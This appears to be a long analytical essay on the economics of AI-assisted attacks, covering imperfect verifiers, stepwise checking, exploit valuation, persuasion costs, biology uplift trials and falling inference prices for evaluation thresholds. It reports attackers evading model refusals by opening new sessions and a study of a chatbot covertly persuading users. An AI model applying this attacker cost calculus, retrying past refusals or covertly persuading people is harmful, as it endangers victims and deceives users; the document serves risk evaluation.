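Cheap checks tend to make mistakes. Suppose a 10-cent check passes every success but also 5% of failures, and acting on each passed result costs $1,000. The attacker makes an average of 100 attempts per success and spends $110 making and checking them. The check passes the one success and an average of 4.95 of the 99 failures. Acting on these results costs about $5,950, so a real success costs about $6,060 in total.

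The model accounts for only $100 of that cost. Halving the price of an attempt would save $50, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of failures would save almost $4,000.

Even this flawed check saves the attacker money, because without it they would have to act on all 100 results, at a cost of about $100,100. An attacker can therefore save a lot by running a cheap filter before an expensive test, and an evaluator who assumes that every attempt needs the full test could greatly overestimate the attacker's costs.

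Checks can also miss successes. If the 10-cent check passed only half of them, the attacker would need twice as many attempts and would act on twice as many false alarms, so a real success would cost about $11,120. Missed successes add much less to the cost when there are no false alarms, because the attacker pays only for more attempts.

Some attackers can act only once. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how likely they are to choose a real success if they pick at random from the results that pass. Let *s* be the share of attempts that pass the check and *a* the share that pass it and are also successes. After *n* attempts, the chance of choosing a success is

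(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

With the 10-cent check, *a* is 1% and *s* is 5.95%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Chance that the chosen result is a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 16.8% |

The check's mistakes hardly matter for the first few attempts. After that, the chance of success levels off at *a*/*s*, the share of passed results that are real, however much the attacker spends on further attempts. This limit is a serious problem for a single-target attacker who expects the first mistake to alert the defenders. A wide-net attacker can act on every result that passes and accept the failures.

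A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second 10-cent check also passed 5% of failures, but independently of the first, a real success would cost about $1,360 instead of $6,060. AI models judging the same answer often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among repeated judgments can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if it lets in wrong answers faster than right ones. That happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

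### Many answers and no answer key

The gap between producing a right answer and recognising it was already large in 2024. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Llama 3 8B, attempt 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. The researchers then used common methods to choose one answer per problem, such as taking the most frequent answer or having another model score them all. Over the same increase in attempts, the method that improved most went from choosing the correct answer on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

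These methods level off beyond several hundred attempts according to the paper's summary, but at around 100 according to its results section. Today's models would do far better on these problems, but voting would still miss a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, because it would not be the most common answer.

Automatic tests made retries much more useful. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Five attempts with this cheap model solved 29.6% of the problems at about 12 cents per solved problem, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% at 54 cents. Buyers can replace skill with cheap retries in this way only if the tests identify the solutions that work.

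The tests were imperfect too. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the software problems, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same solution. They also checked 122 problems from a programming-contest set and found that for 35 of them, the tests rejected some solutions listed as correct.

Tests that pass bad solutions do more harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry simple programming tasks until a solution passed the standard tests, then checked that solution against a much larger hidden set. Solutions from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

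They also calculated how many attempts a user should allow if a wrong solution does damage. The best number was often below ten, even when attempts were free. If a wrong solution does more damage than a right one does good, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

This happens because if many attempts have failed the check, the task is probably hard, and on a hard task most passes are false alarms. In the earlier mix of weak systems (10% success rate) and strong ones (0.1%), with a check that passes 5% of failures, a pass on the first attempt is real about 52% of the time. If the first pass comes on the 21st attempt, it is real about 19% of the time.

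An attacker with a stronger model still needs a good check. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but Iyengar found that programming tests passed a larger share of their wrong solutions.

### What models gain from feedback

A model can also use the result of a check to choose its next step. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this helps, using six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

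The table shows how many percentage points the extra submissions added to the share of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Significant effect of feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2 | 9.3 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16.0 | 12.7 | Yes |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 12.4 | 8.4 | No |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 15.7 | 12.7 | No |
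| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 7.5 | 5.3 | No |

The gain was larger with feedback on every benchmark, though on three of them the difference could be due to chance. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, too few to detect anything but a large effect. On the software, command-line and mathematics tasks, models could check some of their own work by running code, which may be why they needed less outside feedback. That can't explain the result on HealthBench, where they had no such tools.

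The figures without feedback overstate how often an attacker who has no verifier would succeed. McFadyen and colleagues gave the model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. An attacker would have to choose which submission to use. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that another AI model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best submission.

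In all of McFadyen and colleagues' cyber tests, the model found out whether it had succeeded, so the results don't show how much worse it would do without a flag to confirm success. The researchers consider such feedback most realistic where an outside verifier exists, for example where the attacker can run the code and see what happens.

### Checking one step at a time

When an attack has several steps, checking the result of each one can save the attacker a lot of money. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each step costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time.

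| What the attacker can do | Expected cost of completing all three steps |
|---|---|
| Check each step and retry only that step | $300 |
| Check each step, but start again after any failure | $11,100 |
| Check only the final result | $30,000 |

In the cheapest case, each step takes an average of ten tries and costs $100. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, completing the attack takes an average of 1,000 tries at the first step, about 100 at the second and ten at the third. At $10 a try, that comes to $11,100. An attacker who sees only the final result has to pay for all three steps in each of the 1,000 attempts, which comes to $30,000.

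The savings come from noticing a failure early and from keeping the progress made so far, which are separate abilities. An intruder who keeps access to the first machine while trying to reach the second pays close to $300. If a failed move alerts defenders, who then shut the intruder out of the whole network, the cost is closer to $11,100.

Checking the intermediate steps can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. If checking the final result is free, an attacker who can retry each step separately could pay up to $1,485 for each check on the first two steps and still spend less than $30,000. A model that can detect its own mistakes partway through could therefore make an attack much cheaper without becoming any better at the individual steps. An evaluation that reports only complete successes would record the lower total cost but not its cause.

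### Software flaws

Attackers have some of the best verifiers when they look for memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects such access. Carlini and colleagues call it a "perfect crash oracle" and had seen no false positives when using it to check flaws in FFmpeg. They sent Firefox's makers 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real.

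Logic flaws are harder to confirm. The program runs as written but allows something its programmers meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password. Nothing crashes, so there is no automatic signal, and Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check.

False alarms were still fairly rare in a larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as severe as the model had rated them. Someone looking for severe flaws would examine about 1.6 reports for each one found, compared with about six passed results for each success in the earlier example.

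The model's severity ratings had looked better in a smaller sample of 198 flaws, where Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings. The two samples may have had different mixes of flaws, but the larger one suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on a model to rate the severity of its own findings.

Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws now limits progress more than finding them does. Most of that work falls on defenders, who have to deal with every serious report, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works. The attacker can also test exploits on a private copy of the software, and will know that one works if it takes control of the machine.

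Rehearsing an attack on a copy of the target can mislead the attacker if the copy differs from the real one, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's browser exploit. An attacker might have found out that the apparent success was false only by trying the exploit on the real target.

### Laboratory work

In biology, checking whether an attempt worked often requires a physical experiment, which takes materials, equipment and days or weeks of waiting. Cheaper inference doesn't shorten the wait. In one pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular molecule. To confirm the result, they needed mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass. An amateur at home would have had to get access to a mass spectrometer or find another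 way to check.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

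Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If everyone had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, each success would have taken about 3,000 hours of work with AI and 2,400 without it. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial still gives a rough idea of how an attacker's spending would divide between prompts and labour. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 17,000 for each success. At a hypothetical 10 cents per prompt and $20 per hour of labour, each success would cost about $1,700 in prompts and $60,000 in labour, before any spending on equipment. Making the model free would reduce that combined cost by about 3%.

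AI did seem to help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. As the three-step attack showed, a modest improvement at every step could add up to a large one over the whole sequence, but the trial was too small to show whether it did.

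Novices may have struggled partly because they couldn't judge the advice they received. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

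AI makes a bigger difference to novices' scores on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers marked the answers using a key, but a novice without one would have had no easy way to tell which answers were correct.

A model's high test scores are also weak evidence of what a novice can do with it. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models have improved greatly since the trial, so its completion rates are probably out of date. A better model could reduce the number of experiments needed, but each experiment would still take about as long.

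### Persuasion

A political persuader can't tell which people changed their minds because of a conversation, since some would have changed them anyway. Researchers can only compare a group that had the conversation with a similar group that didn't. If support is 5 percentage points higher in the first group, the conversation persuaded a net 5% of people, and dividing the cost of one conversation by 0.05 gives the cost per net person persuaded.

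Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* to estimate the cost of persuading a voter. They spent $199.74 on social media advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people did. Including about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiment, a conversation still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks, which gives a cost of $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people to take part lowered the estimate to between $48 and $53.

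About $1 of the $74 pays for the model and nearly all the rest pays for people's attention, so the cost would still be about $73 if inference were free.

Chen and colleagues estimate that campaign advertisements cost more, at $100 per persuaded voter, but this comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in the real world. The 12 experts they asked gave a median answer of 14% and a lowest answer of 1%. The $100 figure uses the lowest answer, while the chatbot figures assume that the whole effect survives. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

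The chatbot's effect may also shrink outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support by about 1 percentage point in a comparison of 2,566 people, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

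The open conversation persuaded about one person in five, and the covert campaign about one in a hundred. The 95% interval for the covert campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have persuaded as many as one person in 27, or shifted opinion the other way. The cost per success therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, as with a task that a model has never solved. Velez and colleagues detected a small effect on a finer scale that combined three questions. It was so small partly because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the subject came up.

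A persuader testing whether a method works would face the same statistical problem. A simple experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift on a yes-or-no question. Detecting a 1-point shift takes 25 times as many, for the same reason that cryptographers square a small advantage. But the persuader needs to run this experiment only once before using the method on everyone else, and a campaign can win votes without knowing which people it persuaded.

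With some kinds of persuasion, the persuader can check quickly and cheaply whether an attempt worked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. A fraudster can see each victim's payment arrive, just as a fundraiser can see each donation. The ordinary cost per success may therefore be a good guide to the risk of fraud by chatbot, as long as it includes the cost of reaching the victims.

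## When does cost decide whether an attack is made?

A fraudster who sees each payment arrive can compare what a victim brings in with what a success costs. For any attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected loss from getting caught. Suppose an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a success brings in loot worth *L*. Each attempt also carries a chance *k* of a conviction that the attacker would pay *P* to avoid. The attempt pays if

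*p* × *L* > *c* + *k* × *P*

Dividing by *p* gives *L* > *c*/*p* + *k* × *P*/*p*, so a victim has to be worth more than the sum of the expected cost and expected punishment per success.

An attacker's expected punishment can easily exceed what they spend on attempts. If each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the cost per success is $100. If each attempt also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid, the expected punishment is $50 per attempt, or $5,000 per success. The attack is then worthwhile only if a success brings in more than $5,100, and a free model would lower that only to $5,000. Someone in a country that never prosecutes such crimes breaks even at $100, so whether they attack depends almost entirely on the price of the model.

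When an attack gets cheaper, the only new targets are victims whose value to the attacker lies between the old break-even point and the new one. If the break-even point drops from $1,000 to $100, victims worth $5,000 were already worth attacking and those worth $50 still aren't.

### Small victims come into range

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of what an attack is worth to a wide-net criminal:

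value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The cost of an exploit has protected obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. Honest researchers have mostly ignored obscure programs too, because finding flaws in them brings little money or recognition.

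The earlier attacker spends $10,000 on an exploit and then $50 on each victim. If each victim is worth $60, the attacker makes $10 per victim and needs 1,000 victims to recover the cost of the exploit. If the exploit costs only $1,000, 100 victims are enough, so even obscure software with a few hundred users becomes worth attacking. Poorer victims, worth $40 each, stay unprofitable however cheap the exploit is, until the $50 delivery cost falls below $40.

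Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined all of them for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe, which comes to $90 per severe flaw before paying anyone to check the reports. They judged this unprofitable because the average bounty for the same type of flaw was $501, even at companies with millions of users. If a flaw's value is proportional to the number of users, $501 for a million users is about 50 cents for a thousand, and the search would have to become 180 times cheaper. That conversion is crude, because a single victim with a large bank balance could cover the whole $270. An exploit for obscure software may also work for longer, as only one developer replied to the researchers' reports and fixed the flaw.

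AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware treats all victims alike because no criminal has time to read each one's files. A model can read them, though in 2025 this often cost too much. Carlini and colleagues had a model look through a million random web images at about a cent each. It found 12 with sensitive financial information, which works out to roughly $830 per useful image. In an online banking session, a model ordered a $500 transfer for only about $3 in tokens, although the real bank would have asked the customer to confirm it.

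Failed exploits reduce an attacker's profit by a larger percentage than they reduce revenue. The paper overlooks this when it argues that if 10% of exploits fail, the attack loses only 10% of its value. An attacker who spends $10,000 to take in $12,000 makes $2,000, and losing a tenth of the revenue leaves only $800.

Small organisations have another protection, which Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls attacker scarcity. A 50-person company faces little risk of an expert intrusion, even if its defences are poor, because the few people who could carry one out have better targets. A specialist who can make $200,000 from a month's work on a large company won't spend a month taking $20,000 from a small one, even if the job has no expenses. If a model cuts the small job to a day, that job pays twice as much per working day as the large one. But if the model speeds up both jobs equally, the large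 company still comes first, and the small one is in danger only once the specialist has time to spare.

### What an exploit is worth to a thief

Schechter's cost to break measures what a thief has to spend on an exploit. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) worked out what the thief gets in return. They built on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction.

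Their "serial thief" knows a secret flaw in a widely used product and robs one owner after another. Each theft succeeds with probability *r* and brings in *L*. It leads to conviction with probability *k*, at a cost of *P*, which includes any loot the police recover. And with probability *d*, using the exploit exposes the flaw, everyone installs a fix and the spree ends. Call the value of the exploit *E*. The first theft yields *r* × *L* − *k* × *P* on average. With probability 1 − *d* the flaw is still secret afterwards, and the thief again holds an exploit worth *E*. So

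*E* = *r* × *L* − *k* × *P* + (1 − *d*) × *E*

which simplifies to

*E* = (*r* × *L* − *k* × *P*)/*d*

For example, suppose half of attempted thefts succeed, each success brings in $10,000, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000. The average profit per attempt is $5,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to make 20 attempts, so the exploit is worth $80,000.

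| Change | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|
| None | $80,000 |
| Chance of exposure doubles to 10% | $40,000 |
| Chance of success halves to 25% | $30,000 |
| Chance of conviction doubles to 2% | $60,000 |

Doubling the chance of exposure always halves the value, because it halves the expected number of thefts. Schechter and Smith stress this because defenders can raise the chance of exposure even when their police can't reach the thief. They recommend that victims share what they learn about an attack, which makes the next theft riskier. They also cite an older study of household burglary, in which homes that looked likely to report a break-in were burgled less often.

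The thief will build the exploit only if it is worth more than it costs, so cheap AI weakens the deterrent effect of detection. If the exploit costs $50,000, the thief in the example expects to gain $30,000, but doubling the chance of exposure turns that into an expected loss of $10,000. If it costs $2,000, roughly the model fees for one of the Windows exploits described earlier, the thief profits even if the first use always exposes the flaw, because a single theft yields $4,000. After detection, the thief can afford to build another exploit as long as there are more flaws to find.

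The formula also assumes that everyone installs the fix at once. Where many victims update late or never, exposure costs the thief much less.

A thief can also attack many victims at once, before any fix arrives. Schechter and Smith assume that such a "parallel thief" loses all the loot if any attack goes wrong. If each victim adds one percentage point to that risk, the best number to attack is 50, and the expected haul equals the loot from 25 victims. If each adds only a tenth of a point, the best number is 500, and the expected haul equals the loot from 250. Schechter and Smith thought that an automated attack would leave valuable things behind because a program can't adapt to each victim. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to remove that limitation.

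### A few attempts at one target

An attacker with only one target can't make up for a failure by attacking another. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If failures alert the defenders and limit the attacker to *m* attempts, the chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, however much money the attacker has.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts, at $1 each, costs $100 per success, while a stronger model that succeeds on 60%, at $600 each, costs $1,000. With three attempts, the weaker model has about a 3% chance of getting in and the stronger one 93.6%. The weaker model would need 274 attempts to reach the same chance. If the target is worth $100,000, three attempts are worth about $3,000 with the weaker model and $93,600 with the stronger one, so an attacker should be willing to pay the stronger model's price of up to $1,800.

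Few real targets allow a fixed number of attempts. More often, each failure has some chance *a* of ending the attack for good. If *S* is the chance of eventually getting in, then

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *S*

because the attacker either succeeds now or fails, survives the failure and starts again. Solving for *S* gives *p*/(*p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of getting in, 1% model | Chance of getting in, 60% model |
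|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 100% | 1% | 60% |

If *a* is much smaller than *p*, the attacker will probably succeed in the end, and cost per success is a good guide to what they will spend. If *a* is much larger than *p*, the attack will probably end before it succeeds, and the success rate matters more than the cost per success. The same attacker can therefore be a wide-net attacker where defenders watch loosely and face a single-target attacker's problem where they watch closely.

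Attackers can often develop and test an exploit on a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failed attempts. Cost per success then measures what they spend on preparation, while their chance of breaking into the real target depends on how reliable the finished exploit is.

A failed attack may also bring retaliation, and the cost of retaliation grows with the number of failures. On average, a model with a 1% success rate fails 99 times for each success, while one with a 60% rate fails twice for every three successes. If each failure brings an expected $10,000 in sanctions or reprisals, that adds $990,000 to the cost of a success with the weaker model and about $6,700 with the stronger one. An evaluator could include this in the cost per success, though any dollar figure for provoking a government would be mostly guesswork.

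### Attackers who can pay any price

A government that wants a particular secret may not care whether the break-in costs $1,000 or $1 million, so a threshold based on attackers' costs could miss the most capable attackers. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis largely for this reason, writing that states "already have all the resource they could need".

The objection is right for a single prized target, where a better chance of getting in unnoticed is worth more to a state than a lower cost. But states have many targets, and their specialists are scarce too, so cost still determines how many organisations they reach. A state with $10 million can attack 100 organisations at $100,000 each or 10,000 at $1,000 each.

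State-sponsored groups seem to use cheap methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in its 2026 annual review that even these groups often get in through known flaws that victims haven't fixed (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, an AI hacking tool reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This doesn't prove that states would attack less if the tools cost more.

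Terrorists differ from states and thieves. Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from the damage itself, even if they get no loot, and probably think they have less to lose if caught. Because they don't weigh the cost against loot, their limit is what they can afford. A group with $5,000 to spend on cheap attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding if a success costs $100,000 on average, but over a 99% chance if it costs $1,000. Cost may therefore matter more for a poor group that wants destruction than for a rich state or even a criminal business.

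### Cheap attacks that nobody makes

The opposite objection is that many harmful things are already cheap and hardly anyone does them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give an example from image recognition. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny, carefully calculated changes to a picture could make a classifier misread it, and thousands of papers had studied the problem. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases of anyone using such changes to do harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

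Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password or money, is a closer parallel. ChatGPT made fluent emails almost free in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that had given away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing. Better writing might not even help. They cite security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

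Phishers and people hiding from cameras both had plenty of motive, but in one case a simpler method was available, and in the other AI had reduced a cost that was already small. The objection is stronger for attacks that gain the attacker nothing, because a lower price can't make someone want to do damage. The number of such attacks depends on how many people who want to do the damage can now afford it for the first time, which an evaluation of the model can't measure.

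### Which step becomes cheaper

Making one step cheaper makes an attack much cheaper only if that step was a large part of the total cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) based Google DeepMind's evaluation method on this point in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main risk from AI in cybersecurity is that it could sharply cut the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on expert skill. They propose tracking these costs across a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

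To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The experts assumed that a typical specialist at Google would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days of work to money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck. The last column below shows how much less the whole attack would cost if AI cut the cost of that stage by 90%.

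| Stage | Average share of cost | Saving on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious tools | 35.9% | 32% |
| Researching the target | 19.2% | 17% |
| Stealing, spying or causing damage once inside | 17.6% | 16% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 9.8% | 9% |
| Delivering the tools to the target | 8.3% | 7% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6.4% | 6% |
| Installing lasting access | 3.2% | 3% |

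A model that made installation free would save an attacker less than one that made tool-building 10% cheaper. Even free tool-building would only reduce the cost of a $100,000 attack to about $64,000, so it would add attacks on targets worth between $64,000 and $100,000. The other stages would then make up a larger share of the cost. Researching the target, for instance, would go from 19% to about 30%.

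These shares are averages over unusually damaging attacks, and for six of the 13 only one expert made the initial estimate. Costs were more evenly spread in the large data breaches, so a cheaper tool would save less there. The assumption of a skilled attacker matters even more. A stage that takes 3% of a specialist's budget may be one that a novice can't complete however much they spend, and a model that can complete it removes that obstacle for the novice. Irregular similarly argues that a model can matter without carrying out a whole attack if it speeds up the steps that used to be held up for lack of an expert.

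As technical steps get easier, combining them may become the scarce skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that "orchestration", meaning how users coordinate the work, now separates high-risk from low-risk users, and technical skill no longer does. An evaluation that estimates only the cost of individual steps would leave out the work of coordinating them.

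### Have attacks increased?

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using AI tools that security testers had built to check their clients' defences. The attackers ran these tools on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Every weakness they exploited was already known, and the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. We would expect attacks to rise in this way if cost had been holding attackers back, although the greater speed could also have caused the rise.

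The NCSC gave no figures, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't necessarily a rise in attacks overall, since some of these attackers may have done the same thing by hand a year earlier. Three weeks before, the agency's annual review had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but the experts behind it had not yet seen exploitation keep pace with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Earlier in the year, the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same as the previous October. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) adds that hostile governments were behind most of them. A count of major incidents would miss many attacks on small companies, where the effect of lower costs should appear first.

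Breach statistics also suggest that exploitation is increasing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* quotes Verizon's annual breach report, which found that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year before. But the share could have risen because other methods declined, and better AI isn't the only possible cause.

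Individual cases show more clearly how attackers benefit when retrying is easy. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Many use older open models with weak safeguards, and if a model refuses, they open a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the human chose the target and gave only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

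Johnson also writes, too strongly, that attackers now face no meaningful financial or resource constraints in choosing targets. A thief who breaks in still has to turn that access into money, and Schechter and Smith noted that each ransom collected or sale of stolen data adds to the risk of getting caught.

The new tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. In Schechter and Smith's formula, noise should sharply reduce an exploit's value by raising the chance of exposure. But these attackers use flaws that are already public, so detection reveals no secret, and they can keep attacking as long as they find victims who haven't installed the fix.

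## How quickly do falling inference prices move a cost threshold?

An attacker who runs AI tools against unpatched machines will probably pay less for the same work next year. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards once a certain attack costs less than $1,000 per success. A model that needs $100,000 per success today is at 100 times that threshold, but new models keep doing the same work for less, so the developer needs to estimate how soon one will fall below it.

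### How fast the price falls

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. Because the score was the same, the cost per correct answer fell by the same factor.

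The price decline in the example is about six times faster than the average, partly because prices fall most steeply at first. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the task. Costs fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics.

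None of the five benchmarks tests hacking or coding, and estimates for coding are much less certain. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fitted a trend to results on a coding benchmark in three ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which are equivalent to yearly falls of 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated a 4.7-fold yearly fall for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That estimate is based on only 13 models, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

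Economists who track the whole market find slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts AI models' list prices for capability and finds that they fell about 40% a year (1.7-fold) between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates an annual fall of about 70% (3.3-fold). Epoch AI's method seems closer to what an evaluator needs because an attacker can pick the cheapest model that works, although a model that answers science exam questions cheaply may be useless for an attack.

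Zhu also tested whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, and couldn't establish that it had. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest for some level of performance.

### Why the best performance stays expensive

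Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold. A small improvement in the top score can take far more computation. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but gaining the next percentage point takes 100 times as much computation, a record score costs 10 times as much as before.

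A newly possible attack may start out so expensive that only a state or a rich criminal group could afford it. Poorer attackers would have to wait for the price to drop.

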